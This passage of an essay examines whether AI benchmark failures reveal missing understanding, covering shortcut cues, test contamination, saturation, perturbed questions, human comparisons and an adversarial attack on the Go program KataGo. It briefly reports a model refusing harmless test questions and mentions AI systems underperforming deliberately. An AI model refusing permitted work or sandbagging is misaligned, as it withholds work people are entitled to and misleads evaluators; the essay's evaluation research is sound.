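If the second sentence contains cues to the answer, a model given only that sentence should do better than chance. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained such a model on ten data sets. On SNLI it scored 69%, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label and 89% for the best system that read both sentences. It beat the most-common-label baseline on six of the ten data sets, and on one of those it scored 87%, better than the best published result from a system that read both sentences. On the other four it did no better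 than the baseline.

Some of this success may come from knowledge of the world rather than accidents of wording. One of the second sentences was "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", which a system might reasonably lean towards accepting whatever the first sentence said. Poliak and colleagues accept that such knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language, though it isn't what the task is meant to test. Researchers still use this check. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), for example, starts from a model that never sees the first sentence.

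A good half-question score shows that cues are available, but a system that reads both sentences might not rely on them. To find out, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set and named it HANS after the horse. They suspected that models assumed one sentence follows from another if it reuses the same words. This rule usually works in MultiNLI, the large data set the models had learned from, where 2,158 examples fitted it and only 261 broke it. But it can fail, because "the doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "the doctor paid the actor".

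HANS contains 30,000 pairs made from templates. The word-matching rule and two narrower versions of it give the right answer for half of them. BERT, a Google model that was among the best of its time, scored about 84% on ordinary MultiNLI questions. On HANS, it was almost always right when the rules worked, but when they failed it was right less than a fifth of the time, compared with half for random guessing.

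McCoy, Min and Linzen later trained BERT 100 times on the same data, changing only the random elements. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary questions. On HANS pairs that swapped the doctor and the actor, they scored from 0% to 66%, so a version's score on the ordinary questions didn't show whether it would get all of these pairs wrong or most of them right.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found an even more complete collapse in performance. In their test, a model must choose which of two assumptions connects a reason to a claim. For example, the claim might be that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best score was 77%, three points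 below the average for people with no training in the task.

The word "not" was a cue here too. In 64% of the questions, it appeared in only one of the two assumptions, and that assumption was the right one 61% of the time. Someone who followed this cue and guessed on the remaining questions would score about 57%, so this cue alone can't explain BERT's score. But BERT still scored 71% when Niven and Kao gave it only the two assumptions, without the claim or reason.

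They then added a second version of each question, with the claim negated so that the other assumption became correct. For example, if the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the correct assumption is that other search engines redirect to it. Every cue in the assumptions now appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. Even after training on the balanced questions, BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average was 50%, the same as guessing. The earlier 77% was therefore no evidence that BERT had learned the task, although the training set was too small to prove that it never could.

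Later models did much better on HANS. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Si et al., 2023) reports scores of 77% for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and 75% for GPT-3. Following the rules blindly scores 50%. GPT-3 scored 78% on ordinary MultiNLI questions, so the gap between the two tests had almost disappeared. Scores for 2026 models on HANS or on Niven and Kao's balanced questions are hard to find. They would also be hard to interpret, because both sets have been on the internet since 2019 and a model may have been trained on them.

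### How test answers get into training data

Contamination is often unintentional. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, including the files of many benchmarks and blog posts, lecture notes and worked solutions that repeat the questions. The smaller datasets they use later in training may contain near copies of the questions. A developer could also include test questions deliberately to get a better score.

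The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for long runs of words from the test. Most leading developers keep their data secret, so outsiders usually have to search the web instead. Searching misses paraphrases and translations, and a question that was in the training data may have had no effect on the model.

Other methods need only the model's answers. One is to reword the questions without changing the knowledge needed to answer them. If the score drops, the model may have been relying on the familiar wording, or it may just be unreliable.

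A third method removes a detail that nobody could work out from the rest of the question and asks the model to supply it. For example, the tester might hide one of the wrong options in a question about the capital of Australia. A model that writes exactly the missing words may have seen the question before. But if the remaining options are Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, anyone might guess Brisbane or Perth, so the tester needs to know how often such guesses succeed on questions the model has never seen.

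The last method compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training data ends. In March 2023, the programmer Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved all ten of the easy pre-2021 problems he tried from a programming contest site, but none of ten recent easy ones. The sample is small, but a difference that large is hard to explain by luck.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested models on more than a thousand new problems written to match the style and difficulty of a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models scored about the same on both sets.

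### Two audits from 2026

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried the first three methods on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark that Mancoridis and colleagues also used. They took nine questions from each of its 57 subjects and searched the web for each question. They counted a question as contaminated if the search results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. Of the 513 questions, 13.8% met both conditions.

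They also estimate that contamination raised scores by about 4 percentage points. They didn't measure this effect but calculated it by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and then by 0.4, so the estimate is reliable only if 0.4 is right for these models.

Next, they tested six models on 100 questions in their original form and in two reworded forms. The more drastic form described people and things indirectly instead of naming them. Average accuracy fell 7 points, from 61.5% to 54.5%, although their breakdown by subject gives a drop of 11.5 points for what should be the same comparison. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each lost 14.6 points, and GPT-4o lost nothing. GPT-4o had written the rewordings, which may have given it an advantage.

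Reddy M and Karmakar offer thin evidence for their claim that the drops were largest in the most contaminated subjects. Law and ethics dropped most, by 19.8 points each, but the subjects they used, Professional Law and Moral Scenarios, are not on their list of the 15 most contaminated. They point instead to high contamination rates in accounting and philosophy. They also didn't reword any questions that the models had certainly never seen, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from lost familiarity and how much from the new wording being harder to follow.

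They hid part of the text of each question and found signs of memorisation in 72.5% of them. A question counted if the model filled in a missing word exactly, or if its version of a missing wrong option shared at least half the words of the original. They compare the results with random guessing, which would find a missing word about once in 50,000 tries. But language models are trained to predict a word from those around it, and they can often do so in sentences they have never seen. The models also reproduced a wrong option word for word 14% of the time, which is more suspicious, though even that needs a comparison with new questions.

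DeepSeek-R1's results look more like a technical fault than a finding. It got only 29% of the original questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing and far below the roughly 91% its developer had reported on the full benchmark. It also never filled in a missing word or option exactly. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute these results to a kind of memory that keeps the ideas but not the words, but an error in collecting or reading the model's answers would explain them more simply.

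In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) have one copy of a model read a test question and pass it on to a second copy, which has to answer using only what it receives. In the clean version, the first copy passes on the question as fully as it can. In the noisy version, between one and nine copies each delete part of the question, rewrite the rest and add irrelevant material. They reason that damaging a question shouldn't make it easier, so if the score is higher in the noisy version, the fragments have probably acted as cues for something in the model's training data.

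They tested 12 models on 100 questions. Depending on the number of copies, between 4 and 10 of the models did better on the damaged questions than on the clean ones. With one copy, the damage turned 150 right answers into wrong ones and 112 wrong answers into right ones. With nine copies, 116 answers got worse and 180 got better.

Memory is one possible explanation, but a more ordinary one is that the nine copies together passed on nearly the whole question. Each copy had read all of it, and different copies could delete different parts. They may also have clarified the question or hinted at the answer. This would explain why the scores tended to rise as copies were added. The number of models that beat their clean scores is also weak evidence by itself, because one extra right answer out of 100 was enough for a model to count. If damage made no difference, roughly half the models would beat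 their clean scores by chance.

The largest gains are suspicious too. Qwen3.5-35B went from 16% on clean questions to 42% with nine copies, but it scored zero with six, seven or eight. The larger Qwen3.5-122B scored zero with anywhere from three to seven copies, then 54% with eight. Guessing would almost certainly get some of 100 multiple-choice questions right, so the system was probably failing to return usable answers. With nine copies, these two models account for 37 of the 64 right answers gained, on net, across all 12 models.

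Both audits make it plausible that memory helps with some questions, but they don't give a trustworthy figure for how much, because neither used questions the models couldn't have seen.

### Do private benchmarks hold up better?

If leaked answers were the main reason for high scores, benchmarks with private questions should stay difficult for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested this and several other predictions in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They collected the top scores on 60 language benchmarks and checked which were saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close to tell the models apart.

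For each benchmark, they take the gap between the best model and the fifth best, and divide it by the uncertainty in that gap. They call the result R, and the saturation index is

S = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and close to 0 when the gap is large. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The uncertainty was about 3.4 points, so R is about 0.30 and S is 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7.

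Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, with no statistically meaningful difference. They conclude that keeping questions private is not enough to stop a benchmark from saturating. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. The result for smaller benchmarks partly follows from how the saturation index is calculated, because having fewer questions makes scores more uncertain, which raises the index for the same gap between scores.

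This counts against the idea that leakage explains most high scores, but less strongly than it first seems, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If private benchmarks really became saturated half as often as public ones (24% instead of 48%), there would still be about a one in four chance that at least two of the four would be saturated, which would make the two groups look much the same.

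A benchmark can also be saturated without high scores. The top models on LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions to limit contamination, had a saturation index of 0.99 but scored only about 79%. The index shows that these models had similar scores, which could be because they share the same strengths, weaknesses or leaked questions.

A private benchmark isn't always secret, because testing a model that runs on a company's servers requires sending the questions there. Akhtar and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis which found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. Secrecy also doesn't prevent models from using shortcuts. Akhtar and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that, on some multiple-choice tests, models can learn to pick the right option without reading the question. If the writers of a private test tend to make the right option the longest,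 a model that has learned from other tests to pick the longest option can do the same on questions that nobody has leaked.

### How much could leakage explain?

Some simple arithmetic helps to put limits on the answer. Say that a model can answer a fraction a of a test's questions by its own ability, and that it has memorised the answers to a fraction c, which are no easier or harder than the rest. Its score is then

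s = a + c(1 − a)

Memorising a share c of the answers adds only c(1 − a) to the score of a model that can already answer a share a of the questions, because it would have answered some of the memorised questions correctly anyway. If a model can answer 70% of the questions and has memorised 13.8% of the answers, the share that Reddy M and Karmakar found online, its score rises by about 4 points, to 74%. To rise from 40% to 90% through memory alone, a model would need to have memorised 83% of the answers.

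Memorised answers could produce a high score on an old and popular benchmark. If the 72.5% figure measured memorised answers, leakage could take a model from 40% to about 83%. A model that had mostly memorised MMLU in its original wording should have done far worse when the wording changed, but the average drop was only 7 points. A model may still recognise a reworded question and recall its answer, so the effect of memorisation could be larger than 7 points. Zhang and colleagues' new arithmetic problems are better evidence because no model had seen them, and the leading models' scores barely fell on them.

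AI systems have also improved quickly where leakage can't help. For example, they nearly caught up with professional forecasters on Metaculus. Leakage therefore probably adds a few points to many scores and considerably more to some, but it probably doesn't explain most of the progress of the last few years.

It matters much more for individual benchmarks and for close comparisons. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation of why it stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real faults in software. Among the tasks that models often failed, OpenAI found many that rejected correct solutions. It also found that scores increasingly reflected how much of the relevant code a model had seen in training. On MATH-500, where one point separates the first model from the fifth, a few memorised answers could change the order.

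## Does failing a slightly changed question show a lack of understanding?

Since a high score can come from cues or memorised answers, testers often change the questions slightly and see whether the score holds up. It often drops, and many people have concluded that AI systems don't really understand what they are doing. By late 2026, AI had also had successes that counted against that conclusion. That November, a proof produced with the help of AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. In the same month, Google researchers published a test of easy questions on which every model they tried made mistakes. One question was how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

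### Sixteen right answers in a row

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably AI models answer questions that most people find easy. The test has 544 prompts, 58% of which include an image. They are grouped into 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants that need the same skill and should be about equally hard. A variant might rename the people in a story, reorder its clauses or change the layout of a picture, and its answer may differ from the original's. Eighteen models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered every prompt six times, without web search or other tools.

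To score a prompt, imagine drawing four of the model's six answers at random. If c of the six are correct, then

pass@1 = c/6
pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − c, 4)/C(6, 4)
pass^4 = C(c, 4)/C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is 0 when a is smaller than b. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the four drawn answers is right, and pass^4 is the chance that all four are.

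| Correct answers out of six | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The family scores apply the same idea to four drawn answers for each of the four prompts, or 16 in all. *Family pass@4* is the chance that at least one of the 16 is right:

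1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)(1 − a₄)

where a₁ to a₄ are the pass@4 scores of the four prompts. *Family pass^4* is the chance that all 16 are right, which is the four pass^4 scores multiplied together. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two the Family Reliability Gap. The standard is strict. A model that gives 23 right answers out of 24 in a family has a family pass@4 of 100% and a family pass^4 of 33%.

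The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts, and all five had a family pass@4 of 100%. Their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored lowest of the 18 models, at 18.6%. Across all the models, the gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

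Kelly and colleagues conclude that lack of ability rarely explains leading models' failures on these tasks, since the models can solve almost every family at least once. But a model that always solves three of a family's four prompts and never solves the fourth also gets a family pass@4 of 100%. On average, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times. GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were nearly all of this kind. Its pass@4 was 97.9% and its pass^4 was 97.5%, so it got about 2% of the prompts (11) wrong almost every time and was otherwise very consistent.

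### Do the mistakes run in families?

If a model misunderstood the idea behind a family, we would expect it to fail several of that family's four prompts. If it understood the idea but made occasional mistakes, those mistakes should be scattered across families. We can compare the real scores with the scores that different patterns of mistakes would produce.

If every answer is independent, a model with 97.8% accuracy has a 70% chance (0.978¹⁶) of getting all 16 right. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes on a given prompt, but its failures on different prompts in a family are independent, that chance is its pass^4 score raised to the fourth power. If the failed prompts are all in the same few families, family pass^4 could be as high as pass^4.

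| Model | Single attempts | Family pass^4 if all answers were independent | If the four prompts were independent | If whole families failed together (upper limit) | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 98% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84% | 96% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 96% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 81% | 95% | 83.4% |
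| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 94% | 80.5% |
| Average | 96.9% | 60% | 83% | 96% | 85.8% |

The real scores are far above the first prediction, so the models are much more consistent than we would expect from their accuracy alone. But the scores are only slightly above the second prediction, so failing one prompt is weak evidence that a model will fail the other three. This is evidence against the idea that the model lacks the skill all four share. Kelly and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the second comparison. They also found that, among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any mistake had mistakes on only one prompt.

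However, different models tended to fail the same prompt. In one family of four spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Together, the 18 models gave 78 wrong answers out of 108 to that variant, and only 11 wrong answers to the other three prompts combined. Something about that prompt was hard for AI systems in general, although it passed a manual check and the other three required the same skill.

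None of these scores measures how often models fail easy questions in ordinary use. The researchers kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they selected the variants in a similar way, with seven models. Sixteen of the 18 models in the final test came out after the prompts were finished, so the researchers weren't selecting for those models' mistakes. But most of the 16 were successors of models used in the selection and probably share some of the same weaknesses.

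### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's *competence*, their knowledge of a language, from their *performance*, how they use it on a particular occasion. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit ran away" is a grammatical English sentence, but most people lose track of which animal did what. With a pencil and some time, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat ran away. Their first failure came from the limits of memory, so it doesn't show that they didn't know English grammar.

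In any test, a wrong answer is evidence of missing competence only to the extent that a competent system would probably have answered correctly. Suppose a system that understands a subject gets 2% of questions wrong, and one that doesn't understand it gets 50% wrong. A wrong answer to a randomly chosen question is then 25 times as likely from the second system, which makes it strong evidence that the system doesn't understand. If blurry pictures raise the first system's error rate to 20% and the second's stays at 50%, the ratio falls to 2.5.

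A mistake is even weaker evidence if the tester goes looking for one. Over 200 questions, the system that slips 2% of the time has a 98% chance of making at least one mistake, and the other system is practically certain to make one. Showing that a system has made *some* silly mistake therefore barely distinguishes the two. The collections of AI blunders that circulate on social media have this problem. Kelly and colleagues started from such posts when choosing their categories, but then measured how often each model failed, which is much more informative.

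### New numbers in old problems

In a well-known paper, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) were quick to infer a lack of competence from changed scores. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school arithmetic, and made 50 new versions of the set by changing the names and numbers. They then tested 25 models. For 21 of them, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range of scores on the new versions. Scores also varied between the new versions, by more than 12 points for Google's Gemma2-9B and by about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini.

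Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were matching patterns from their training data and couldn't do genuine logical reasoning. They also wouldn't expect the scores of a grade-school student who really understood mathematics to vary so much when only the names changed, though they didn't test any students.

Chance alone can produce this much variation. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems, the standard deviation of its score is √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such scores would typically differ by about 18 points. Real problems differ in difficulty, which makes the expected spread smaller, but a spread of 12 or 15 points still isn't surprising. It is evidence that the model makes mistakes, which was already clear from its average score. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2024) called for wider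 use of confidence intervals and hypothesis tests, especially in studies of something as loosely defined as reasoning.

The lower average on the new problems needs a different explanation. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models, using a statistical method that does not treat 50 versions of one problem as 50 independent problems. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new problems also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. After adjusting for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. A student who adds 12 and 7 correctly might slip on 1,238 and 767 without misunderstanding addition.

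In five of the eight models, the change was also no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats. With only 100 original problems, a test can easily miss a real drop of a few points, so these results don't rule out a drop in the other models. Some models may well have memorised the originals. But Długosz and colleagues make a good case that no single explanation fits all the models, and that the original results were too weak to support a general claim about reasoning.

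### Was the question fair?

Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger drops in accuracy when they added a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Two models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Every model did worse on problems like this, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

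*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a blog post that tested newer models, suggests that added details may lower scores because some aren't clearly irrelevant, which has little to do with the models' reasoning. The original problems with irrelevant details were never released, so the tests used 945 new ones, with details written by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 all did considerably worse when the details were included. But many of the details could reasonably change the answer. For example, one problem about a basketball player's points mentioned that officials had later reclassified three of his baskets as two-pointers. After GPT-5.5 removed every detail it didn't consider clearly irrelevant, 117 problems were left. On these, the details lowered the models' scores by at most 2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

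Since GPT-4o was in both studies, its recovery can't be due to progress in AI. The filter may have caused some of it, though. If language models share a tendency to treat irrelevant details as relevant, GPT-5.5 might have thrown out the problems that exposed this tendency. A second AI auditor kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero, which is reassuring. Having people judge whether the details were relevant would have been better. The kiwi problem seems clear enough, and 185 is the wrong answer to it.

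In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "none of the other answers". A model that works out the diagnosis and doesn't find it among the options should choose the new option, while one that picks whatever looks most familiar will choose a wrong diagnosis. A clinician checked the changed questions and found 68 of the original 100 suitable.

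All six models did worse on the changed questions. DeepSeek-R1 lost about 9 points, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from about 81% to 43%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The two trained to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, lost the least. These results are good evidence that the original scores overstated how well some of the models could do without seeing a familiar right answer.

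The change also makes the task itself harder. Many medical questions ask for the *most* likely diagnosis or the *best* next step. When the best option is missing, a doctor has to decide whether the best remaining one is good enough. The clinician's check was meant to remove questions where this was unclear, but even on the others, rejecting every named option takes more confidence than recognising the right one. Doctors might therefore do worse too, but Bedi and colleagues didn't give them the questions, so we can't tell how much of the drop is specific to AI.

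Flawed questions are common even in a simple test. After checking their prompts with people, Kelly and colleagues still removed 115 of the 251 remaining families because of ambiguous wording or pictures, incorrect reference answers, unreliable grading or variants that changed the task. In an audit of the final results, an AI judged that about 3% of the answers marked wrong might be defensible. Flawed questions could account for a larger share of the best models' apparent mistakes, because those models make few real ones.

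### Seeing, answering and trying

About 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* were errors of visual perception. The largest groups were mistakes about a position, direction or path in an image (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, classified the errors using one wrong answer for each prompt and model. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon independently put the share of visual errors at 72%, so the figure is probably about right.

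In 173 of the 303 miscounts, the answer was off by one or had one wrong element. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, repeatedly caused errors. A model that reports six keys instead of seven may still understand what counting is. A tester could check by describing the keys in words and asking the same question. If the model then answers correctly, the problem was with seeing the keys.

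Extra reasoning also helped Gemini 4 Carbon much more on mathematical and rule-following tasks than on visual ones. When it used little reasoning instead of a lot, its family pass^4 fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual tasks. The low score on the mathematical tasks understates what the model can do, because it did very well when it reasoned for longer. More reasoning can't help much on a visual task if the model has misread the picture.

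Some failures occur even later, when the system gives its answer. In 42 of the 132 wrong answers where a model slipped while carrying out a simple text procedure, it worked out the correct result and then wrote down something else. Safety filters caused other failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, although the questions were harmless, which lowered its family pass^4 from 67.4% to 63.0%. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures, which makes sense if the aim is to measure reliability, but we can't learn from a refusal whether the model understood the question.

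Lack of effort is another possible cause. A bored student who hands in a half-finished test may understand more than the test shows, and an AI system may also do less than it can.

### Would people do any better?

People make silly mistakes too, so it is more useful to compare an AI system with real people than with an ideal person who never makes any. Kelly and colleagues made this comparison for their models. Four people answered each original prompt, with no time limit and no help beyond pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. On the 315 candidate prompts, they were right 80.3% of the time. In one case, three of the four named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. If a language model did that, many people would take it as a sign that the model didn't understand the question.

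On the 136 originals in the final test, people scored 90.8%, below the single-attempt score of each of the top 12 models. (The models' scores also include the variants, but these were about as hard for them as the originals.) The comparison favors the people, because the researchers had selected prompts that caused models trouble and removed every prompt that fewer than three of the four people solved. The models have one advantage in that they don't get tired or careless the way people do, although for some purposes that is what we want to measure.

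Nobody gave people the whole test, so there is no human score for family pass^4. If a person had a 90.8% chance of getting each prompt right and their answers were independent, they would get all four prompts in a family right 68% of the time, and all 16 answers right 21% of the time. A person's mistakes probably aren't independent, just as the models' aren't, so the real figures might be much higher. But we can't assume that people would score close to 100%.

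People did best on visual questions and worst on mathematical and reasoning tasks, while the models did the reverse. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Few would conclude from this that the people didn't understand logic, and it would be odd to judge a model more harshly for miscounting mugs.

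Kelly and colleagues checked whether the reliability gap came from questions that some people also found confusing. When they looked only at the 86 families whose original prompt all four people had solved, the gap was almost unchanged, at 7.0 to 80.6 points. So the models have weaknesses that people don't share, at least on the original prompts. This result doesn't settle whether those are weaknesses of understanding.

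A fair comparison also requires similar instructions and practice. Earlier researchers had concluded that language models were worse than people at handling nested sentences like the one about the rat, the cat and the dog. Lampinen (2024), in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, noticed that the people in those experiments had received instructions and training, while the models were given no examples. Large models did better than the people when Lampinen gave them a short prompt containing much less information than the human training. The human data also suggested that people might have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences at the start.

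Practice can also give models an unfair advantage. A model may have read thousands of problems like those on a test, and a person who had studied that many would probably do better too. The right comparison depends on what the test is meant to show. People and models should get the same brief explanation if the test is whether a system can learn a new task from one, but people should get to practise if the test is what each can do after as much practice as they need.

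### A weakness that survived repair

A failure in the board game Go is harder to explain away. The program KataGo plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program purely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of their games with KataGo at superhuman settings. Yet the attacking program was weak enough at Go that human amateurs could beat it.

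It won by letting KataGo build a ring of stones around one of its groups, then gradually surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo didn't defend the ring until it was too late, and lost a large number of stones at once. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the trick and won 14 out of 15 games against a KataGo bot without computer help during play.

Most of the usual excuses for a failure don't apply to KataGo. It receives the exact position of every stone, so it can't have misread the board. The rules are unambiguous, and the program was trained to win. Letting it look further ahead made the attack less effective but didn't stop it. The same kind of position caused the failure repeatedly, so it wasn't a rare slip.

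The weakness also remained after three attempts to fix it, which Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* KataGo's developers had added examples of the trap to its training. The researchers trained another version of the program against one attacker after another, and built a third program with a different type of neural network. These changes gave some protection against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won about 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against the three programs, respectively. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

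KataGo very likely had not fully understood when a group of stones is in danger. A human player who grasps the rule for capturing stones can apply it to a ring as easily as to any other shape. KataGo seems to have learned something that agrees with the rule in almost every position in ordinary play but fails for large rings. Random games against strong opponents would hardly ever have revealed this, because strong opponents don't normally play in ways that lead to large rings.

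The failure is narrow, and KataGo may still understand a great deal else about Go. The contest was also lopsided, because the attacker could practise without limit against an unchanging copy of KataGo. No human champion has ever faced such an opponent. A champion would probably have noticed the trick after losing to it once or twice, but learning from a loss is different from having understood more before the game.

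### Languages that nobody speaks

Changing a question can also give evidence *for* understanding, if the change makes familiar patterns point to the wrong answer and the system still gets it right. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) uses invented languages for this purpose. Critics often call language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase from 2021. The strongest form of the idea is that a model's output reflects only surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur near each other, and never the meaning of what it has read.

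The researchers described the rules of fictional languages in ordinary English, choosing rules that were rare or unknown in real languages. They gave no sample sentences, so the models had nothing to copy. The first of three kinds of task compared what a model did when a rule only appeared in its prompt with what it did when told to use the rule. The second told the model to disregard similarities in meaning that usually influence word choice. The third asked it to translate sentences into forms that looked completely different but kept the same relationships. Five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Qwen, each produced 50 outputs for every rule, usually from three wordings of the same prompt.

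For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. Surface patterns would usually have led the models away from these answers, so Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the models must have represented something of what the instructions meant. They call this abstraction, but say it isn't evidence of understanding like a human's.

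The conclusion seems right, though it refutes only an extreme position. Much of the evidence is that outputs moved in the direction the rule required, and a model's outputs can do that while still breaking the rule most of the time. The models also differed greatly in how well they did.

Zimmerman and colleagues are nevertheless critical of benchmarks. A plausible answer doesn't show whether the system used the meaning of the question or surface patterns, because in ordinary language the two usually lead to the same words. They conclude that a system can do well on a benchmark that lacks *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. This is consistent with their more positive finding, because a test whose patterns favour a wrong answer can show abstraction, while one whose patterns favour the right answer can't, even if the system is capable of it.

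Success can therefore show more than failure. If a tester has ruled out luck, memory and shortcuts, one good run of answers shows that a system *can* do something, at least in those conditions, but a bad run may have causes other than inability. Zimmerman and colleagues needed only to find some models that followed the rules, while someone trying to prove that language models can't reason would have to rule out every other reason for their mistakes.

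### Which failures point to missing understanding?

Benny's wrong answers in mathematics are a useful model because anyone who knew his rules could predict them. A system that doesn't understand an idea should usually show a similar pattern, failing questions that depend on that idea but doing no worse on other questions. The pattern should persist when the tester rewords the questions, allows more time and checks that the system has read them correctly. People who understand the idea should find the same questions easy under the same conditions.

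A system might also have no stable idea of a concept, as Mancoridis and colleagues suspected of some models that contradicted themselves. Its mistakes would then be harder to predict, but they should still be concentrated in questions about that concept, and be much more common there than its usual mistakes on other questions of similar difficulty.

KataGo's losses fit the first description well. Someone who knows about the ring can predict which games KataGo will lose, and the weakness reappeared after KataGo was trained against examples of it. The small drops on GSM-Symbolic don't fit, since they were mostly indistinguishable from chance or plausibly explained by the size of the numbers and the format of the prompt. The medical results are in between. The weakest model's drop was too large to be chance, but one study with one kind of change can't show whether the cause was poor medical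 reasoning or a tendency to avoid "none of the other answers". Changing the patient's symptoms so that a different listed option becomes correct would help to distinguish the two.

Most mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam* don't fit either, because they involved images and rarely recurred across the rest of a prompt's family. The exception is the 8% of wrong answers in which a model gave the standard answer to a well-known riddle although the prompt had changed a crucial detail, or accepted a false premise. To follow up, a tester could take one such riddle and write 20 versions, changing the crucial detail in half of them and only the names in the rest. If a model gave the standard answer to all 20, even when it could correctly repeat the changed detail, it would be reasonable to say that it had learned the riddle's answer without understanding why it was right.

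## Is accurate prediction enough for understanding, and is it needed?

In most of the cases so far, wrong answers revealed a lack of understanding. The astronomers of ancient Babylon are a harder case, because many of their answers were right, yet it is doubtful that they understood what they were predicting.

### Babylonian tables and Greek pictures

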